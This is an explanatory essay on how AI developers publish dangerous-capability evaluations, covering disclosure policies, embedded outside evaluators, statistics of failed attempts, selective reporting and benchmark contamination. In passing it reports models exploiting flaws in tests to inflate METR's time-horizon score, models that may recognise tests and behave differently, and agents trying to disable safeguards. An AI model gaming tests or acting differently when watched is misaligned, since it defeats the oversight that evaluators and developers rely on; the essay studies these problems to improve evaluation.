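- any conflicts of interest

Some of these items require a lot of detail. For instance, if one model graded another's answers, the report should include the grading model's version, its prompt, and the extent to which people checked its grades. ISED wants other evaluators to be able to repeat the test where feasible.

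ISED makes an exception when the questions themselves are dangerous. It would then have evaluators describe how they wrote and validated the questions, perhaps with a few invented examples. To protect a test from contamination, it also recommends keeping a large share of the questions secret. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the secret ones, it has probably seen the published ones before. ISED doesn't specify the exact share, and notes that evaluators are still debating it.

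### Publish findings and leave methods to the developer

Under this answer, which is roughly current practice, the developer publishes its conclusions and scores, and as much about the method as it thinks useful. California's law requires little more. Developers seldom defend this arrangement as a general principle, so one has to infer the case for it from what they do and the reasons they give for withholding particular details.

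Good tests take a lot of work to write, and publishing their details can ruin them. OpenAI's troubleshooting test, for example, is useful because no model could have read its protocols online, and printing the questions would change that. Even a description of the test might do some damage, because a company that knew which kinds of mistake the scientists had planted could write a thousand similar questions and train its model on them. The model's score would then rise by more than its skill in the laboratory.

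Developers' second reason for withholding information is safety. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't share everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it could help malicious actors. A description of how testers got a model to assist with an attack can also show others how to do it. ISED agrees on this point and would withhold from the public any feature of a test that could help someone misuse a model.

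Whether a detail is dangerous can also depend on timing, because a weakness may be harmless once the developer has fixed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A developer knows which weaknesses it has fixed, but a general rule about what to publish can't take that into account.

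The third reason for withholding methods is to protect trade secrets, and outsiders tend to trust it least. Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and evaluation methods can reveal both. If a developer publishes the scaffold and token budget that got the best results from its model, rivals learn how to get better results from their own models.

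This argument can also be made on safety grounds, without sympathy for a company's profits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up should worry about that too. Cotra wants rivals to read each other's documents and copy their precautions, but a rival may also copy whatever makes a model more capable, and the same paragraph can contain both. For example, a company that describes how it monitors 1,000 agents at once also reveals how it runs them.

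Methods also change quickly, as OpenAI's revisions to its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra showed. A detailed rule about what to publish might suit this year's tests but miss important information about next year's. Developers might also delay improving a test if they had to justify every change publicly. ISED wants more standard reports, but it also warns that an overly rigid approach could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

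Cotra and the developers could agree that the science is immature and still draw opposite conclusions. She thinks outsiders need to see the evidence because no settled methods exist. A developer can answer that nobody should set reporting rules until people know which details matter, and that its own staff, who run the tests every week, are the most likely to find out. California lets companies design their own safety practices for much the same reason.

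Developers can have discretion over what they publish and still face limits. California penalizes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a report can draw public criticism, as Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Shared measurements could also help, because if every developer ran the same test in the same way, readers could compare the scores without a separate account of each developer's method. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and common ways of reporting incidents.

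These reasons don't cover every omission. It is hard to see how an attacker or a rival would benefit from knowing how many times a developer ran a test. Defenders of discretion can say at most that developers are still learning how to write system cards, and that the cards have improved a good deal without a law prescribing their contents.

### Let trusted outsiders examine the methods

In October 2026 Anthropic proposed giving outside evaluators deep access to its information, because it can't publish everything itself. The evaluators would then publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The company hoped they would come to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. It had begun by giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

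According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the METR team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. The company can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will work inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

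The main argument for this arrangement is that insiders can learn things they wouldn't find in any published document. They can ask follow-up questions, read the transcripts, and talk to the engineer who wrote the grading program, while readers of a system card can check only what the developer thought to include. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that many risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally, which outsiders can't see by testing the finished product. It also argues that developers can better control their secrets when evaluators work on the premises.

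Cotra's experience at METR supports the argument about access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, she and her colleagues had to send companies a list of questions, each obviously connected to the risk that a model might act against its developer's intentions. They could ask whether a model reasoned in some form other than English, but they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them. Cotra thought this left no room to discover problems nobody had foreseen, so she is keen on having evaluators work inside companies.

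Supporters of outside evaluators disagree about what the evaluators should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, then report the results publicly. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring would catch an agent that tried to disable a safeguard, and the evaluators could test this by staging such attempts. Cotra would prefer evaluators to choose their own questions, because she thinks developers' current claims are too vague to test and leave out important subjects.

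They also differ over how much information the public should get. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising the alarm when evaluators find something serious. The terms METR set out in October give it the right to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted parts.

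The arrangement works only if developers can trust evaluators with their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Anthropic expects evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models, including how tests go wrong, and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

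Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in July 2026 and proposed a permanent standards body led by the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The body would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the whole industry down if necessary. Its tests would look for threats to national security, according to TechNews' *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構* (2026).

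Hassabis says the pace of progress calls for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". A standing body could change its tests as models improve, which answers the worry that a fixed rule would soon be out of date. It could also give every company the same test, so that results could be compared across developers. It would probably have to keep most of its tests secret, particularly those about weapons, so the public would learn little more than which models had passed.

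The idea has support among his competitors. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that his essay had prompted leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss an industry standards body. Elon Musk suggested instead that companies test one another's models before release, and wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Rivals have the skill to do this and a strong incentive to find faults, but developers want to keep their methods secret from rivals most of all.

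### What each answer would reveal about the laboratory test

In the imaginary laboratory test, the model got 44% of the 150 questions right and the median specialist got 48%. The table shows what the public would probably see under each approach.

| | Publish as much as possible | Developer decides | Trusted outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and scores | Yes, with the margin of error | Yes | Yes, with the evaluators' own verdict |
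| Description of the method | Yes, including prompts, number of attempts and grading instructions | As much as the developer chooses | The evaluators' account, apart from redactions |
| The 150 questions | Some real or invented examples | No, unless the developer chooses | No, but the evaluators can read them |
| Transcripts | Where they are safe to publish | No, unless the developer chooses | Perhaps extracts in the evaluators' report |

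Suppose the test has two faults. The specialists could search the web while they worked but the model couldn't, and the official answers to six questions are wrong, so the model lost marks for answering them correctly.

A full description of the method would reveal the first fault. Readers would see that the comparison was unfair to the model, which might well beat the specialists if it had web access. If the developer chose what to describe, it might or might not think to mention the difference in web access. Outside evaluators would probably notice it and could report it.

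The six errors in the answer key are harder to find. Correcting them would raise the model's score from 66 right answers to 72, or from 44% to 48%, which would match the median specialist if the errors had not lowered the specialists' scores. A biologist reading the published description could not find the errors, because under ISED's guidance most of the questions stay secret. An evaluator inside the company could, but only if she knew enough biology to doubt the official answers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said of METR's access to Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

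The three approaches should not be ranked from most open to least, because publishing a description lets thousands of people see part of the test, while inviting evaluators in lets a handful see nearly all of it. A developer could do both by publishing everything except the questions and asking two outside biologists to check those. Cotra and Anthropic might both accept that for a test like this one. They would find it harder to agree about a test whose method revealed how the developer trains its models.

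### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values. Cotra thinks it is in the public interest to know how companies train systems that will make many consequential decisions, and someone who agrees may want openness even where it doesn't make tests more accurate. But most of the arguments above rest on predictions about the effects of publishing, which evidence can help test.

The case for letting developers decide whether to publish their methods is much stronger if readers can learn from a finding without knowing the method behind it. The effect of the scaffold on CORE-Bench scores shows that the method matters in some cases. Readers need to know how often a fuller account would have changed their conclusion about whether a model is dangerous, and whether a description of the method is enough or they also need the questions and transcripts.

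Publishing test questions can spoil a test. It is less clear how quickly this happens, how much of a test a developer must withhold to prevent it, and whether describing the method does similar harm. If describing the method is harmless, keeping tests usable requires hiding only the questions. But a model that has read about a test might recognise it and behave differently, so even a careful description could do harm.

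Whether publishing a method helps attackers or rivals depends on what they already know. A terrorist learns nothing from a method that is in any biology textbook, and a rival laboratory may have worked out the same scaffold months ago. Having to publish every method could also change how developers test their systems. They might run better tests because they expect critics, or run fewer and avoid the ones most likely to embarrass them.

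Under the compromise, a small group of trusted evaluators works with the developer's permission and subject to its redactions. Its success depends on whether they will find what the public would want to know and be able to report it, and whether anyone has to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants a duty to fix those faults, and channels for reporting model failures to the right people outside the company.

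## What an outsider can conclude from a published finding

A common argument for publishing methods, that a finding means little without them, is mostly right for findings that a model can't do something and much less so for findings that it can. If a model breaks into a test network once, it has the ability to do so, whatever prompts and tools it used, unless it cheated or had already seen the solution. When a model fails, a reader who doesn't know the method can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the testers did too little to draw it out. Developers rely on such failures when they call a model safe because it lacks a dangerous ability.

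The strength of a finding as evidence also depends on the claim it is used to support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what the claim is, what the company tested, and whether the two match. In the imaginary laboratory example, a score of 44% is good evidence that the model misses many errors in written protocols, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't help somebody make a weapon.

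| Level | What a reader can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclusion | What the developer is prepared to say in public | Nearly everything else |
| 2. Scores | How large the error from chance is, if the number of tasks is known | Whether a low score means weak ability or weak elicitation, and which scores the developer left out |
| 3. Description of the method | How hard the testers tried, and in which direction known faults push the score | Whether they did what they describe, and how many other runs there were |
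| 4. Items, code and transcripts | Whether the model failed, refused or cheated, and whether the grading was right | Whether the published record is complete, and whether more effort would have raised the score |
| 5. Access | Whether the result holds up when somebody else runs a test | Abilities that the outsider lacks the money or skill to elicit |

A reader who sees only a developer's conclusion has to consider what the developer stood to gain from it. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities under its safety policy. The announcement was fairly believable even without any scores, because it committed the company to stronger and more expensive safeguards. It was also a kind of advertisement, since customers want powerful models. Announcing that a model is harmless doesn't commit a developer to any extra safeguards,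 so readers have more reason to ask for the evidence.

### Zero successes in 50 attempts

Suppose a developer lets its model attack a simulated company network 50 times, and the model fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the model's true chance of success is p on each, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

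(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. In most such cases, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit.

| True success rate | Chance of 50 failures in the test | Chance of at least one success in 100 later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 10% |
| 1% | 61% | 63% |
| 3% | 22% | 95% |
| 6% | 5% | almost 100% |

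A model that succeeds 1% of the time would probably fail every attempt in the test, but would probably succeed at least once for someone who tried 100 times. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%.

Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on the attacker. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. At $10 an attempt, a 1% success rate means an average of $1,000 per successful break-in. Other attackers can't risk so many failures. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the gpt-oss tests, estimates that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. The paper suggests that this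 might be feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

A reported success rate of 0% can be consistent with a wide range of true rates. In those same tests, OpenAI ran 30 trials on each of five simulated networks, and no model completed any of them unaided. Thirty failures on one network are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%. OpenAI's main measure for these networks was the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which would be 70% at that rate. The true chance is probably far lower, since the models failed on all five networks.

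All these limits apply only to the elicitation that the testers used. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reports that Meta elicited a model badly on some cyber tests. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. An error bar around the 5% would not have revealed this problem, because error bars describe how much the score would vary if the same testers repeated the test in the same way. Stein-Perlman still thinks the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

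OpenAI reports that larger token budgets, which raised scores in the tests described earlier, also improved performance on one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks by up to 59%. It advises evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising at the largest budget they tried. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI says its hacking results are probably lower bounds.

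### What a description and a transcript add

A single sentence about the method can change what a reader can conclude from a score. Wallace and colleagues explain that they compared models and experts on only one question for each of the 52 protocols in OpenAI's troubleshooting test. With 52 questions, the margin of error for a score near the 36.4% threshold is about 13 points either way, rather than the roughly eight points a reader would calculate by assuming that the models answered all 156 questions. A model that scored 30% might well belong above the threshold.

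A description of the method can also make a flawed test more convincing. OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss would add little to the biological abilities of models that anyone could already download. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, but did not retrain the rival models. This made gpt-oss look stronger by comparison, so its true lead is probably even smaller than the one they measured. A reader with only the scores might have dismissed the comparison, or accepted it without knowing about the flaw.

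Descriptions can contain mistakes that readers can often spot but not resolve. The card gives 54% as the experts' "consensus" score on an older protocol test, while the paper gives it as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. The card also reports that no model solved any of the simulated networks, even with hints, but in the paper Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints". They tested a slightly earlier checkpoint, which may explain that difference.

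The full transcripts would probably settle the question about hints, and they would help with the harder question of why the model failed at cyber tasks. Wallace and colleagues report that it often failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. They see these as signs of limited general ability that more training on hacking would not fix. An experienced scaffold builder might read the same transcripts and conclude that better software would fix half of the failures.

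Reading transcripts can lower an estimate of ability as well as raise it. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes the model had obtained by exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours. The higher figure was an honest score, but nobody could have corrected it from a description of the method, because the testers did not know about the cheating until they reviewed the model's successes.

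An outsider with access to a model can catch a developer that lies. Published documents can't guarantee this, since a company could leave out or alter transcripts. But access isn't always enough to check a result. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing to retrain gpt-oss, so a low score from a university group with a smaller budget would not confirm OpenAI's result.

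### The best of many runs

A developer could publish every question and transcript from one run and still mislead readers by not mentioning 26 other runs. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operators turn the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Newspapers and companies treated the leaderboard as a ranking of the world's best models.

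*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site and published a score for only one. Shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then made one model public, and it ranked second.

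Even if all the versions are equally good, their scores will vary by chance, and the highest is likely to be too high. If the errors follow the usual bell curve with a standard error of 10 points, the average exaggeration is as follows:

| Number of equally good versions | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

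Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with models from Cohere, where several of them worked. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the error bars of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. They are right, but a company that picks the highest of several scores benefits from that noise. Their better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes gradually reduce the effect of the lucky ones. By their calculation, a company that tested 50 versions would have an advantage of only about 11 points after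 3,000 votes, and eventually none.

LMArena also objected to a simulation in the paper, because the researchers had chosen how much the versions differed and that choice determined the result. The simulation is also weak evidence of the size of the effect, because Singh and colleagues give the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena runs it.

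Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena less about the remedy than about the numbers. They want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. LMArena also stressed that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought this missed the point, because the unpublished scores would show readers how selective a company had been.

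A developer testing for dangerous abilities would be tempted to publish the lowest score instead of the highest. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 break-in tasks, and the developer tests ten nearly identical checkpoints once each. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 14% on average. The developer can publish that score with a full description of the test and complete transcripts, all of them accurate. Unlike a Chatbot Arena score, it will not be corrected by later votes. Readers can allow for the selection only if they know how many runs there were, and they can be sure of that number only if the developer committed to it beforehand.

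### Whether the scores support the conclusions

Even when scores are honest and complete, readers still need to know why the developer thinks those scores show that a model is safe. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't explain this. He also thought the companies elicited their models' abilities poorly and told outsiders too little to judge how poorly.

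One of his examples is OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which meant that they had not yet reached its "High" threshold. On the first of four tests, o3 did so well that OpenAI considered the test nearly exhausted, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought that such results suggested a dangerous ability, or at least did not rule one out. OpenAI did not explain why it had concluded otherwise, and Reed and colleagues found a similar omission in the same report.

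Stein-Perlman's other main complaint, about elicitation, is harder to prove. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, more than twice what Anthropic got from the newer model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. Weak elicitation is the obvious suspicion, though there may have been a good reason for the gap. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked his examples of bad elicitation because they were striking, as there was too little public information for a systematic study. The examples show that a developer's score can be far too low, but not how often this happens.

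Readers on two forums responded, though no reply was identifiably from a developer. One defended Anthropic's very high thresholds, arguing that existing tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of little use to a criminal. The same reader criticized Anthropic for not explaining its reasoning. Another reader, Nick Laing, asked why companies would report results that made them look bad, but added that outsiders can check some claims on the public models. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much this mattered, because he doubted that test results influenced companies' decisions much.

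The defence of high thresholds is reasonable. But if a developer believes that beating experts on one written test proves little, readers should also give little weight to a failure on another, unless the developer can explain why that one is harder to pass without real skill.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

That summer, OpenAI gave outsiders a closer look at its testing by letting METR and two other reviewers examine its retraining of gpt-oss. In October 2025, METR published an account of its part in the review. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text.

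The reviewers saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. They also questioned the researchers for an hour. Most readers get less than this, but the transcripts were not from gpt-oss. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions about eliciting dangerous abilities or adding tests that it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea.

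METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out the following:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent | All |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI put the total at nine of 17. The difference may come from the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR counted as only partly addressed.

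Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the older of OpenAI's two protocol tests. METR explains that o3 had exceeded the expert comparison on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA. Whether a model counted as "High" therefore seemed to depend heavily on this one test. Stein-Perlman had looked for an explanation close to this in the o3 report, but it became public only because someone reviewed a different model.

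An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected it, blocked websites where a model might find the answers, and reran all the models. In the gpt-oss card, every model, including o3, scores below the median expert's 42%. Some of the apparent strength that worried Stein-Perlman may therefore have come from a faulty test, although neither he nor any other reader of the scores could have known.

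These corrections lowered scores, which suited OpenAI. Other changes made the test of gpt-oss more demanding. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, which gave it direct practice at the skill being tested. OpenAI also added the troubleshooting test. Gpt-oss still fell short of the experts on both tests. Outsiders can see why this result makes OpenAI's claim about the model's limits considerably more convincing than the original experiments would have made it.

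OpenAI rejected some of the reviewers' recommendations. One reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. It also declined to use its more elaborate scaffold on every test because it expected little further gain.

OpenAI only partly addressed one of METR's recommendations, which was to state clear criteria for "High" capability. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides by a "holistic process" in which test results are one of several considerations. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them or how it had registered them.

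Registering a threshold in advance reassures outsiders only if someone other than the developer has a copy. METR would ideally like developers to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they shared the updates with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

METR also had to delete a passage on how OpenAI responded about the thresholds, because it compared the published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. A reader of the review can be fairly confident that OpenAI's elicitation was serious and that the company had listened to criticism, but can't check whether gpt-oss was below OpenAI's threshold for biology, because nobody outside the company has seen where the threshold lies. Reviewers sometimes see more than this. Anthropic, for example,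 gave METR an unpublished supplement for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

### How far the reports of 2026 answer the critique

Developers have since changed their claims, which has removed part of the problem. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, but that safeguards kept the models safe. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up to his critique, Stein-Perlman found decent evidence for the filters at OpenAI and especially Anthropic, and very little at Google DeepMind. A developer that assumes its model is dangerous no longer has to show that a low score reflects weak ability, but it does have to show that its safeguards work, which requires a different kind of evidence.

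Developers also explain their thresholds better in words. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model can reach "Critical" cyber capability either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given a general instruction.

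Readers of these definitions know what the developer means, which was often not true in 2025, but they still have to rely on the developer's judgement about which scores meet the definitions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in some of its tests. It also finds that companies' safety policies are fuller than before but sometimes still lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. A review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published after Google's April 2026 update, likewise concludes that the policy relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

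Some critics accept a developer's conclusion but don't trust the process behind it. In his review of Claude Opus 4.6, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process for deciding was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later model. Stein-Perlman's complaint therefore still applies when a developer says that a model lacks an ability, though developers now say this less often about the most capable models.

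### What publication cannot reveal

A developer could publish everything it has and still not know how its model behaves in situations that nobody tested. In a review of Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more of the same kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally, in a note added six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The zero-success calculation doesn't help here because it assumes that future attempts resemble those in the test. A user's unusual request, or the actions of an agent that has been working for three days, may not resemble them at all.

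Test scores are also weak evidence of how much harm people will do with a model. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss use harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other things could matter, such as how easy a model is to retrain or how often it makes up facts. The amount of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they need and how well others can defend themselves. People without a laboratory may be unable to hurt anyone even with a model that passes a test of dangerous skills. A criminal who needs help with only one step may get it from a model that fails the test. Researchers can learn about actual harm from incidents and studies of real use, but only after people have started using the model.

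Finally, a finding describes a model with the tools and training available at the time of the test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks when its scaffold condensed the record of earlier work but kept the relevant parts, which helped the model keep track of long tasks. An earlier test without this technique would have given the same model a lower score. Wallace and colleagues list several ways others might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, including more varied training data and scaffolds that divide a task among several copies of the model.

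METR's review did not cover the possibility that a biotechnology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which criminals with few resources could then use. If something similar happened with a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could test it again and add safeguards or withdraw it, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss from people who have already downloaded it.

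## Whether publishing a method spoils the test

Developers who keep their tests secret often argue that a published test soon stops working. Its questions can get into the training data of later models, which then answer from memory (contamination). Developers can also tune a model to a test they know about, for example by training it on similar questions. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would with ordinary users (evaluation awareness).

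Publishing the questions can contribute to all three problems. Publishing the method without the questions can't put those questions into training data, but it can help developers tune their models to the test and may help a model recognise it. All three problems also occur with tests whose questions and methods are unpublished. On the whole, the evidence supports hiding the questions while a test is in use, and gives much less reason to hide the rest of the method.

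### Questions in the training data

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that had become a standard part of model announcements. In each task, the model tries to fix a bug reported in an open-source project, and hidden tests check the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models had seen some of the answers in training, and many of the tasks they still failed were faulty.

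To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. For some tasks, the models could reproduce the original programmers' fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks.

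The models could have been trained on the answers even if OpenAI had kept its list of 500 tasks secret, because the benchmark's tasks come from 12 public Python projects and the repairs were on the web before anyone chose them for a test. On one task, the hidden tests required an option that the instructions didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 had learned roughly which version of the project introduced it.

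Contamination was only part of the problem, since faulty tasks would have lowered the score of even a model that had never seen them. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct fixes.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence that whole test sets have reached training data. The researchers studied four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers and in one case a typo from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced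 all of it along with the official answer. By that standard, 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked into ERNIE, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

It is harder to say how much the leaks raised ERNIE's scores. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. But this assumes ERNIE could not have solved any of those questions without the leak. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, excludes the leaked questions instead.

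| Benchmark | Leaked into ERNIE | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it hadn't recited. But it may have seen those questions in training too, so its score could still overstate its ability. Measuring that ability would require testing it on new questions of the same difficulty.

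*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that shows how much contamination can raise scores. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, about 11 points more than the clean one. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Contamination therefore raised the score with little extra training, but training on far more clean data raised it further.

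Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but reworded versions are hard to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched part of Olmo 3's public training data. For every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, they found at least one training example that amounted to the same problem. They found such duplicates for 76% of a set of harder problems from the CodeForces programming contests. They also tried the filters that several developers have described, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

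Many such duplicates probably arose independently of the benchmark. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers often need to write. Keeping the exercise secret would not have removed their code from the web. Test writers can address such cases by writing more original questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half it had not trained on. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000 examples, accuracy on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's own data, so the experiment shows how much duplicates at this rate could raise test scores, but not that MuSR's published scores are too high.

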